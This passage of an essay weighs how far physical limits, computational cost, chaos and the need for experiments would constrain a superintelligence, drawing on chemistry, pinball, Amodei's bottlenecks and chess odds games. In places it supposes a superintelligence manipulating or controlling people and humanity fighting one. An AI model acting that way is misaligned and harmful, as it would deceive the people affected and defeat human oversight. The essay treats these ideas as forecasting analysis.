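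Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's hardware, rejects this comparison. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post criticising his view, quotes him as saying that a connection in the brain does something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and that sending signals along the wiring takes even more. He concludes that the brain is close to the best that conventional computing can do.

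In the comments, Cannell accepts that reversible or quantum computers could eventually do better, but says he means only the kind of computer that people know how to build. His critics reply that a superintelligence might not be limited to that kind. Two scientists interviewed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also doubt that the brain is near Landauer's limit. The physicist Jess Riedel points out that nerves burn far more energy than their simple signals require (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020), and David Wolpert makes a similar point about single neurons (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020).

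I think the two sides are mostly describing different limits. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, may already be about as small as they can be. That may well be true of fibres that signal by letting charged atoms through tiny pores, but it isn't evidence of how small copper wires can be.

Cannell's answer matters for how quickly AI could improve. He argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is near the practical limit, an AI that matches it will already have made most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency. But an AI could still do more thinking in total by using more power. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much as five million brains.

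Better software could also get more thinking out of the same chips, and there is no simple physical limit on these gains. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 operations in learning everything they know by adulthood. An AI that took 10^29 operations to learn only as much would have room to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. They then guess how much more efficiently than a human a mind could learn with better lessons and a better design, which brings the total possible improvement to about 10^13-fold, with a range from 10^9 to 10^17. The first step is based on a real example, the human brain, but the rest is much more speculative.

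### Why Lloyd's limit says nothing about real machines

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the fastest computer that physics would allow. As Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least

πħ/2E

to change into a state that is completely distinguishable from the one it was in, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second. Splitting the work among more parts doesn't help, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly. Lloyd took a one-kilogram computer and assumed that it could use all its energy, mc^2, for computing. The answer is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

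A present-day AI server does very roughly 10^17 logical operations a second per kilogram, counting the many small steps inside each multiplication. The physical limit is more than 10^33 times higher. But almost all of a computer's energy (mc^2) is in the mass of its atoms. To use it, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and correcting them produces heat. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to pass through a one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

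Lloyd also considers ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, and gets about 10^40 operations a second. This is still far too high to guide engineers. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

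If an engineer can remove 10,000 watts of heat from a one-kilogram computer that erases a bit at every step, the computer can do at most 3.5 × 10^24 steps a second, which is 10^26 times below Lloyd's limit. Cooling sets this lower limit, and Lloyd's formula doesn't include cooling, wiring or the computer's material. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowered his limit a thousandfold for computers that work in parallel and a billionfold for those that work one step at a time, but neither change affected chip designers' plans.

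In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the physicist Dan Roberts gives an even more remote limit. He calculates that if people kept adding AI chips to a computer, it would collapse into a black hole at about 10^37 chips. By his figures for the chips' size and weight, that computer would have more than a hundred million times the mass of the Sun. Roberts uses the limit to argue against imagining AI as an all-powerful god, but he says it probably makes no difference to people who think of AI as a technology, even an extremely powerful one.

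### Fuel, materials and machines that copy themselves

For fuel, too, the highest limit, mc^2, is much harder to approach than the table suggests. A kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel yields about 4 × 10^12 joules, because operators replace the fuel after only a small part of its uranium has split. Fusing a kilogram of deuterium and tritium would yield about 80 times as much. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into iron, as happens in stages inside massive stars, would yield nearly 200 times as much as the reactor fuel, but still less than one per cent of mc^2.

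To get the rest, a superintelligence would need antimatter or something as exotic as the magnetic monopoles described earlier. Antimatter could in principle store energy very compactly, but it is no help as a source of energy because there are no known deposits and making it takes at least as much energy as it releases. The realistic room for improvement in nuclear fuel is therefore probably a factor of tens or hundreds, though a machine that now runs on chemical fuel could gain far more by switching to nuclear power.

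Living things are the best evidence about machines that copy themselves. In a warm, rich broth, the bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about 20 minutes. One bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, but if it and its descendants kept doubling at that rate, they would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or 20 hours. They always run out of food long before that. Copying is also easier for the bacterium than for a factory working from raw materials, because the broth supplies many of its parts ready-made. It grows more slowly when it has to make them from sugar and salts.

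No factory comes close to copying itself. A car plant buys its steel, computer chips and robots from other companies, which depend on many more. Bacteria prove that the laws of physics allow a self-copying machine a few thousandths of a millimetre long that runs at room temperature, but they don't prove that a machine made of steel, or one in a desert, could copy itself as quickly.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that biology shows only a lower bound on what is possible. It points out that ribosomes make only proteins, yet they can lead to bone because some of those proteins gather the minerals that harden it. It also says that organisms are nowhere near the limits of energy efficiency or strength. The claim about strength is clearly right. Spider silk breaks at about 1 billion newtons per square metre and the best carbon fibre at about 8 billion,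 but in 2008 physicists measured 130 billion in a tiny, flawless sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. Nobody can yet make a cable that strong, because large pieces contain flaws and a cable breaks at its worst one.

### Where each side is right

Evidence from power plants, solar cells and rockets supports Sanders's view that a superintelligence's energy supply would look fairly familiar. Physics limits how much useful energy anyone can get from a given supply, and engineers have had good reason to work towards that limit for decades, since a small gain in efficiency saves a lot of fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about computing, where both chips and brains are far from any known physical limit, and they are probably right about self-copying machines.

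A technology with little room to improve in efficiency can also have a lot of room to improve in other ways. Builders started work on the record-breaking plant at Keadby in August 2018 and handed it over in March 2023, according to Modern Power Systems. A superintelligence could make the plant at most about 1.3 times as efficient without higher temperatures or a different kind of generator, but no law of physics requires construction to take four and a half years.

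A superintelligence could also build more devices. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world economy now captures, though no single panel could improve by nearly that much. The speed at which automated industry could grow towards that total matters most in a war, and so do the limits on lasers and sensors.

Most machines also combine parts that are at very different distances from their physical limits. A superintelligence could make a hydrogen-oxygen rocket's exhaust only about 1.2 times as fast as today's. It might improve the rocket's steering computer thousands of times over, but that would help much only if the rocket had been missing its target because of poor calculation rather than too little speed.

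## Whether designs can be computed from the laws without experiments

An engineer who knows the physical limit on a machine's performance still has to find a design that gets close to it. A superintelligence might be able to calculate a working design from the laws of physics without building prototypes. Some computational physicists doubt this. They accept that a superintelligence would know every law it needed, because the laws are publicly available, but they expect it to run short of computing power and data long before it reached any limit set by physics.

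### The cost of solving the equations

The band gap is a good test of whether designs can be computed without experiments. It sets the light that a solar cell can absorb and the colour of an LED, and transistors depend on it. Given the positions of all the atoms in a new crystal, a computer could in principle calculate the band gap to within one per cent by solving only the Schrödinger equation.

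Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 10^3 possible positions. Writing down the quantum state of one electron therefore takes 10^3 numbers, and by the rule in the first section, 28 electrons take

(10^3)^28 = 10^84

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is only what it takes to write the state down, and the computer would still have to solve the equation.

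Physicists therefore simplify the problem with density functional theory (DFT), in which they track only the density of electrons at each point. On this grid, that takes a thousand numbers. The theory is exact in principle, but it needs a formula called the exchange-correlation functional, which gives part of the electrons' energy, and nobody knows a usable exact version.

The simplest substitute is the local density approximation, or LDA, which treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It is fast, but it often predicts band gaps that are half the true size or less. A method called GW predicts band gaps more accurately. As an electron moves through a crystal, the other electrons shift out of its way, which weakens its effect on electrons farther away. GW calculates this weakening, which takes much longer than an LDA calculation.

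For N electrons, the running time typically grows as N^3 for LDA and N^4 for GW. Suppose LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and the running times of the two methods differ only in these exponents.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These times are illustrative, not measured. The largest supercomputers have far more than 128 cores, and programmers have written versions of both methods whose running time grows more slowly for some materials. But when running time grows as N^4, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

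Even GW isn't accurate enough for the test. Its quicker versions can miss the true band gap by 20 per cent or more. A more thorough version, tried by Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev in 2006, was still off by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. So a physicist using these methods couldn't guarantee one per cent accuracy for an unfamiliar crystal, however long the computer ran.

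The calculations are still useful, because physicists rarely rely on them alone. Someone looking for a new solar-cell material can simulate thousands of candidates with little computing power, discard the hopeless ones, simulate the rest more carefully, and make the last few in a laboratory.

A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but only if one exists, which is a question of mathematics. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that no efficient method can calculate the exact functional for every system, unless a class of problems that experts think are hard even for quantum computers turns out to be easy. But their proof is about the worst cases, and an engineer can often choose which materials to work with.

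### Learned approximations, quantum computers and proteins

Approximations have improved recently. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers made by training a neural network on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules. The training energies came from much slower calculations, which agree with experiment to within about one kilocalorie per mole (the unit chemists use for reaction energies). So most of Skala's training data came from solving the known equations by computer rather than from new laboratory work.

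Skala's average error on a standard set of chemistry problems is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, or about 3 per cent of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. That is lower than the error of the best functionals of a slower type, whose running time grows as N^4 or faster, compared with N^3 for Skala. But Luise and colleagues say that reliable predictions of experiments usually need errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole.

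The remaining error matters because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. If molecules must get over an energy barrier E before they react, the rate is roughly proportional to

e^(-E/kT)

which is the same factor as in the laser example. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five. An error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of about a hundred. A chemist designing a catalyst could easily pick the wrong candidate.

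Microsoft trained Skala only on atoms and molecules, so solids are a harder test. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, found that it did well on 13 forms of ice. Compared with a calculation that needs much more computation, its average error in the energy that holds the ice together was about 0.3 kilocalories per mole. For the band gaps of 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 electron volts, far smaller than that of common methods needing similar computation. Predicting silicon's band gap of about 1.1 electron volts to within one per cent would require an error roughly 40 times smaller than that average.

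Pototschnig and colleagues also gave the program the measured positions of the atoms before it calculated these band gaps. In a separate test, the program calculated the spacing between atoms, and its crystals were consistently too small. Someone designing a material that nobody has made would have no measured positions to give it.

Quantum computers might avoid the problem of the 10^84 numbers. Ten qubits, the quantum versions of bits, can label about a thousand positions, so 280 perfect qubits could hold the state of the 28 electrons in salt. But real qubits make errors. Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated in 2021 that simulating the cluster of metal atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia would take about four million qubits and four days, with most of the qubits correcting errors in the others. The simulation needs billions of operations, while Helios, a machine that the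 company Quantinuum launched in November 2025, had 98 qubits and made about one error in every 1,300 operations on a pair of them.

No law of physics prevents building a larger quantum computer, and a superintelligence might build one sooner than humans would. The computer would give it a much better way to calculate the properties of molecules, though perhaps not all of them, because finding a system's lowest-energy state can be hard even for quantum computers.

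AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in a blind test in 2020, predicts how a chain of amino acids folds up into a protein. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. It learned to make these predictions from about 170,000 known protein structures instead of solving Schrödinger's equation. Biologists had worked out most of those structures over several decades by firing X-rays at crystals. AlphaFold therefore supports both sides, because it made many future experiments unnecessary but needed the results of many earlier ones.

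Designing a new protein is harder than predicting the shape of an existing one. In 2024 DeepMind used a program called AlphaProteo to design proteins that stick to chosen targets, such as part of a virus. In laboratory tests, the share of designs that worked ranged from 9 to 88 per cent across seven targets, and none worked for an eighth. Earlier methods often required biologists to test tens of thousands of designs for each target. A superintelligence that improved on AlphaProteo might need to test only a few, but sticking to a target is simple compared with what most machines do.

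### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Better methods of calculation don't help much with chaotic systems, because there the trouble lies in the starting measurements. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error δ₀, and the error doubles every τ seconds. After t seconds, it has grown to about

δ(t) = δ₀ × 2^(t/τ)

If the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time

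t = τ log₂(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction time grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. As in the weather example in the first section, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction only by the time the error takes to double about ten times, and a millionfold improvement extends it by about twenty doublings.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works this out for a pinball machine. The essay belongs to the same AI Impacts series as *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers, each with radius R = 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. The player wants to keep the ball between them as long as possible.

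Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of where the player aimed. Because the bumper is curved, the ball meets a surface tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by twice that, or 2d/R. By the time it has travelled 5 centimetres to the next bumper, it is off course by at least

2Ld/R = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the player starts with an error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, to 2.4 centimetres, and the ball could miss the next bumper. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

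He takes the width of an atom as the limit partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can fix an object's position and speed exactly at the same time. That limit is too strict for an 80-gram ball, because the principle alone would allow an aim about ten million times more precise. But the extra precision would add only about ten bounces, which hardly affects his conclusion. A good machine today, aiming to within a hundredth of a millimetre, could manage about five bounces, and atomic precision would allow about two and a half times as many.

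People can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, as AI Impacts notes in a companion page. For example, nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris at noon on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than the average noon in January.

People may be chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but that it is an open question whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. If it does, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly what someone would do, which would make it harder to control that person precisely for a long time. But it might not need exact predictions, since confidence tricksters persuade people to hand over their savings without being able to predict exactly what they will think.

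### Choosing problems that can be solved

Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, which keeps it away from the bumpers, instead of trying to predict 12 bounces. Heninger sees this as evidence of the ceiling, because the players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. A commenter in the forum discussion of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* concludes instead that control usually means avoiding such situations. The best players do far better than beginners on the same unpredictable table.

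A person can also control an unstable system without predicting it far ahead. Nobody can say which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will be leaning in ten seconds, but the person holding it can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand to correct each error before it grows too large. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which normally swings chaotically. Vibrating it fast enough can make it stand upright and stay there.

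The same post objects that if unpredictable systems made ambitious plans impossible, humans couldn't have built cities or gone to the Moon. The argument from chaos therefore works only if humans have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world, and nobody has given a good reason to think so. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, also accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them.

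In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar reply to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argue from computational difficulty. Naam points out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate. He infers that greater intelligence would bring diminishing returns. Gwern thinks this inference fails at several points.

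People rarely need an exact answer. By 2007, programmers working on Deutsch's example, the travelling salesman problem, had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by shortening its route by another 0.05 per cent.

Someone facing a hard problem can often change it into an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at recognising where it is, so the owner paints barcodes on the floor. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann had the weather in mind, and nobody has learned to steer storms. Balancing a broom upright is easier because the person holding it can see its whole state and push hard enough to correct it.

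Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large effects. A delivery company with a profit margin of only a few per cent would gain a great deal by cutting its costs by one or two per cent. Small gains in accuracy matter in the same way when many predictions must all be right. If a machine has 100 new parts that must all work, and the designer's calculations for each part have an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the machine works first time is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the chance for each part is 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to about 90 per cent.

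This calculation also supports the sceptics, since a designer who never tests anything has to get every part right in advance. Testing the parts one at a time would let her find and fix any that fail. A superintelligence that skipped testing would have to be very accurate or use far fewer new parts.

A superintelligence could also choose designs whose behaviour is easy to calculate, as Drexler does in exploratory engineering. An engineer who makes a beam three times as thick as her calculation requires doesn't have to predict the exact load at which it will break. This is probably the best answer to the argument about band gaps, because a superintelligence that couldn't predict the band gap of an unfamiliar crystal could build with silicon, which people have measured for decades.

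But a superintelligence that chose only predictable designs would have to give up most of the design space, including any computationally irreducible devices whose behaviour it could find out only by running them. The remaining designs would also tend to be ones that human engineers could check, since wide margins and well-understood parts make a machine easier for everyone to analyse. A superintelligence that worked without experiments would therefore be less likely to produce an unrecognisable strategy than one with a good laboratory.

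### What a superintelligence would still have to find out

Some people who expect more from a superintelligence point out that the known laws of physics would fit on a postcard. They think that once the laws are known, experiments are mostly a way to save computation, and that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than humans do.

For many questions, an experiment is the fastest way to get the answer, and it can save an enormous amount of computation. A salt crystal settles into its lowest-energy state without anyone having to store the 10^84 numbers that an exact calculation would need. A technician can grow a new crystal and measure its band gap in days or weeks, while the exact calculation would never finish on any ordinary computer.

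The postcard also leaves out the present state of the world, which someone has to measure, as with the silicon block in the first section. The human genome has about three billion letters, and biologists had to read them out of human cells. Similarly, suppose a man's password is the name of his first cat, which a previous owner chose. A superintelligence could talk to him for a week about his work and politics and learn almost nothing about the password, because the cat's name has hardly any connection with either subject.

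However, a superintelligence could read every published measurement and notice connections that nobody has seen. Nobody knows how many experiments this would save, and the number humans need is a poor basis for an estimate.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would limit what it could do.

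| What limits the AI | Amodei's example | How far it might get round this |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | It might replace some animal experiments with quicker ones on cells |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | It might get a bigger accelerator built sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic | It could predict only slightly further ahead |
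| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials for new medicines | It might help to design better trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Of these five, only the last is about physics. Amodei expects the others to slow an AI down a lot at first and less as time goes on. In biology, he thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make the most important discoveries come at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system it comes from since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

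If a fraction f of a single project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, an AI that did everything else instantly could finish the project at most 1/f times as fast. With f at 40 per cent, that is two and a half times. This limit doesn't apply to Amodei's tenfold figure because he thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once, even though each experiment would take as long as before.

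A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. This is a fair point about laboratory methods, which have changed a great deal, but it is weaker when the process being studied is itself slow. To learn whether a treatment prevents a disease of old age, researchers may have to wait for people to grow old, unless they have found an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. They would also need long studies to establish that the sign is reliable.

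Experts also need this kind of data. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters become very good at their jobs, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't. A forecaster faces much the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right. A superintelligence might learn more from each result, but it would have less to learn from in a field where results are slow or ambiguous.

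### Mathematics and biology in autumn 2026

Two announcements in autumn 2026 show how much the need for experiments varies between fields. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematical results follow from axioms, so producing and checking the proofs doesn't require a laboratory. People still have to check that the theorem in Lean matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

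Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and picked out 20 for a closer look. One of these genes was next to a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic says the same search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

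Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key results with Claude, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

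Nobody outside the company can easily tell who is right, and the answer affects how much we can learn from the case about what an AI can work out for itself. If Claude had learned of the system from Mestre's group, it was partly repeating a discovery that had taken people years. The Irish Times mentions a similar complaint from a mathematician who had been using OpenAI's models to work on a problem that OpenAI later claimed to have solved. In mathematics, such a dispute affects who deserves the credit, but anyone can check the proof without settling the dispute.

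The enzyme system is harder to check, because the DNA sequence alone doesn't reveal what the system does. Claude took less than a day to search sequences that biologists had spent years collecting, and Anthropic's human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that people might be able to program the system, as they do CRISPR. But they don't yet know its function, and other scientists haven't formally reviewed the results. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the findings were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. To find out what the genes do, someone will have to put them into cells and watch what happens.

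## What contests with fully known rules show

Both players in a chess game know all the rules and can see where every piece is. Premise 1 of the argument from known physics, that humans already know the relevant laws, is therefore true in chess by definition. Humans still can't compete with the best chess programs, so knowing the laws isn't enough to keep them competitive.

### From noughts and crosses to go

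Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 positions, and a child can learn to avoid losing, however intelligent the opponent is. Chess has more than 10^44 positions, and people have studied it for centuries without finding a way to guarantee a draw.

Chess players have ratings that predict how they will do against each other. If one player's rating is D points higher than her opponent's, she should score an average of

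1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

points a game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives her about 76 per cent of the points, and a lead of 1,000 gives her 99.7 per cent. Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more, and the program Stockfish has a rating of about 3550. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts his own rating at about 1100, which gives him one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish. He thinks the true figure is lower still, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

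In go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and the other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of possible states as about 10^172. Around the start of 2017, a version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo won 60 fast online games against top professionals without losing any.

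A commenter under Ted Sanders's post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests treating these three games as a series and extending it towards domains with even more possible strategies. The step from noughts and crosses to chess is obvious from the results, but the step from chess to go isn't, because humans lose almost every even game at both. Chess and go differ in how much the human experts had got wrong.

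Go teachers used to tell students not to invade a corner early at the point three lines in from each edge, because this gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo often played this invasion in its online games, and professionals soon took it up. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses that move as its main example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

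### Familiar moves that still win

In chess, the experts' ideas held up better. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the game in less than a day by playing against itself, without copying human games. Sanders points out that it found no secret shortcut to winning and arrived at openings that people had played for hundreds of years. He says experts can explain why most of its moves are good candidates, though not always why AlphaZero chose one over another. Human players learned from it to advance the pawn on the king's edge of the board a little more often, and to worry less about giving up pawns to hem in the opponent's pieces.

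*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* supports this. Researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the activity of AlphaZero's network, although it was never trained on human games.

Sanders also says he would bet his life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. He thinks it would win 100 games before they won one, even if they had a day for each move. The grandmasters would know all the rules, recognise the openings and understand most of the moves, but they would still lose because AlphaZero makes fewer mistakes. So even if Sanders is right that a superintelligence's plans would look familiar, recognising them wouldn't help much in a contest against it.

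Schut and her colleagues tested whether people can also learn the ideas behind AlphaZero's less familiar moves. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn from examples of it and if it contained information missing from human games. Each pattern they kept gave them a set of puzzles based on the same idea.

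In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to prepare, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles of this kind before and after studying AlphaZero's moves, and all four improved. The study, which Schut and colleagues call preliminary, supports a modest form of Deutsch's claim that people can come to understand whatever a machine understands. But the researchers had already discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are too hard to teach. The four were also among the best players ever, and learning a few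 new ideas did not make them as strong as AlphaZero.

### How much an extra queen is worth

The weaker player can also win by starting with more pieces, a handicap chess players call odds. Sanders takes AlphaZero's rating to be about 3500 and a pawn to be worth about 200 points, so he estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should reliably beat it. The Elo formula predicts that the grandmaster would score 99.7 per cent of the game points.

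titotal tried something similar with Stockfish. He played ten games in which it started without its queen, and lost only one. An 1100 player who scores 90 per cent is about 380 points stronger than his opponent, so Stockfish without a queen was playing at roughly 700. The two were about even when Stockfish started without its bishops. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before he managed a draw, and played about 30 more before he won.

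He won at queen odds by avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever he could. Players commonly count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so he started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would increase that lead to 50 per cent, at 27 points against 18, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

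titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there is no point in discussing the details because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answers that the same reasoning would prove that Stockfish could beat him without its queen, which it usually couldn't.

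But Stockfish isn't designed for odds games. It chooses moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for picking the one a human would find hardest to answer.

Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, for odds games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, tunes these programs and runs them on his home computers. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training a network took 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically against other networks that imitate human players. The network learns what people tend to miss, and when it looks ahead, it assumes the opponent will keep missing it.

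This training made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) gives 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, or 33 per cent, as the best earlier result by a program playing grandmasters without one of its knights. A network trained for knight odds then scored 83 per cent against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. That is an improvement of about 400 points by the rating formula, although the opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

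The table gives results from several such matches. The times are the minutes each player has for the whole game plus the seconds added for each move.

| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| A knight | Liang | 3 + 2 | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
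| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| A rook | Players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Nakamura is one of the strongest fast players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost a match at knight odds by 14 to 2, and drew one at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player usually has about a minute per game. He expected the extra rook to help him much more than the extra knight had.

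In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14, and he lost more games than he won on his first day.

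In April 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needs a rating of about 2350 to break even against Leela when it starts without its queen and gets no knight in return, in games of three minutes plus two seconds a move. For games of ten minutes plus five seconds a move, his estimate was about 2150. Sanders's figure of 1500 is therefore far too low for a program trained to play at odds in fast games. Even a grandmaster rated 2500 would score only about 70 per cent in three-minute games.

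### What more time does for the weaker player

In slow games, Sanders is probably right. On 29 November 2025, 19 strong club players in Jerusalem played the odds programs for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* calculates that Leela played at a rating of 2321 without a rook, compared with 2909 in the fast games against top grandmasters. If its rating without a queen also fell by nearly 600 points, Leela would play slow games at about 1750, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would score nearly 99 per cent against it.

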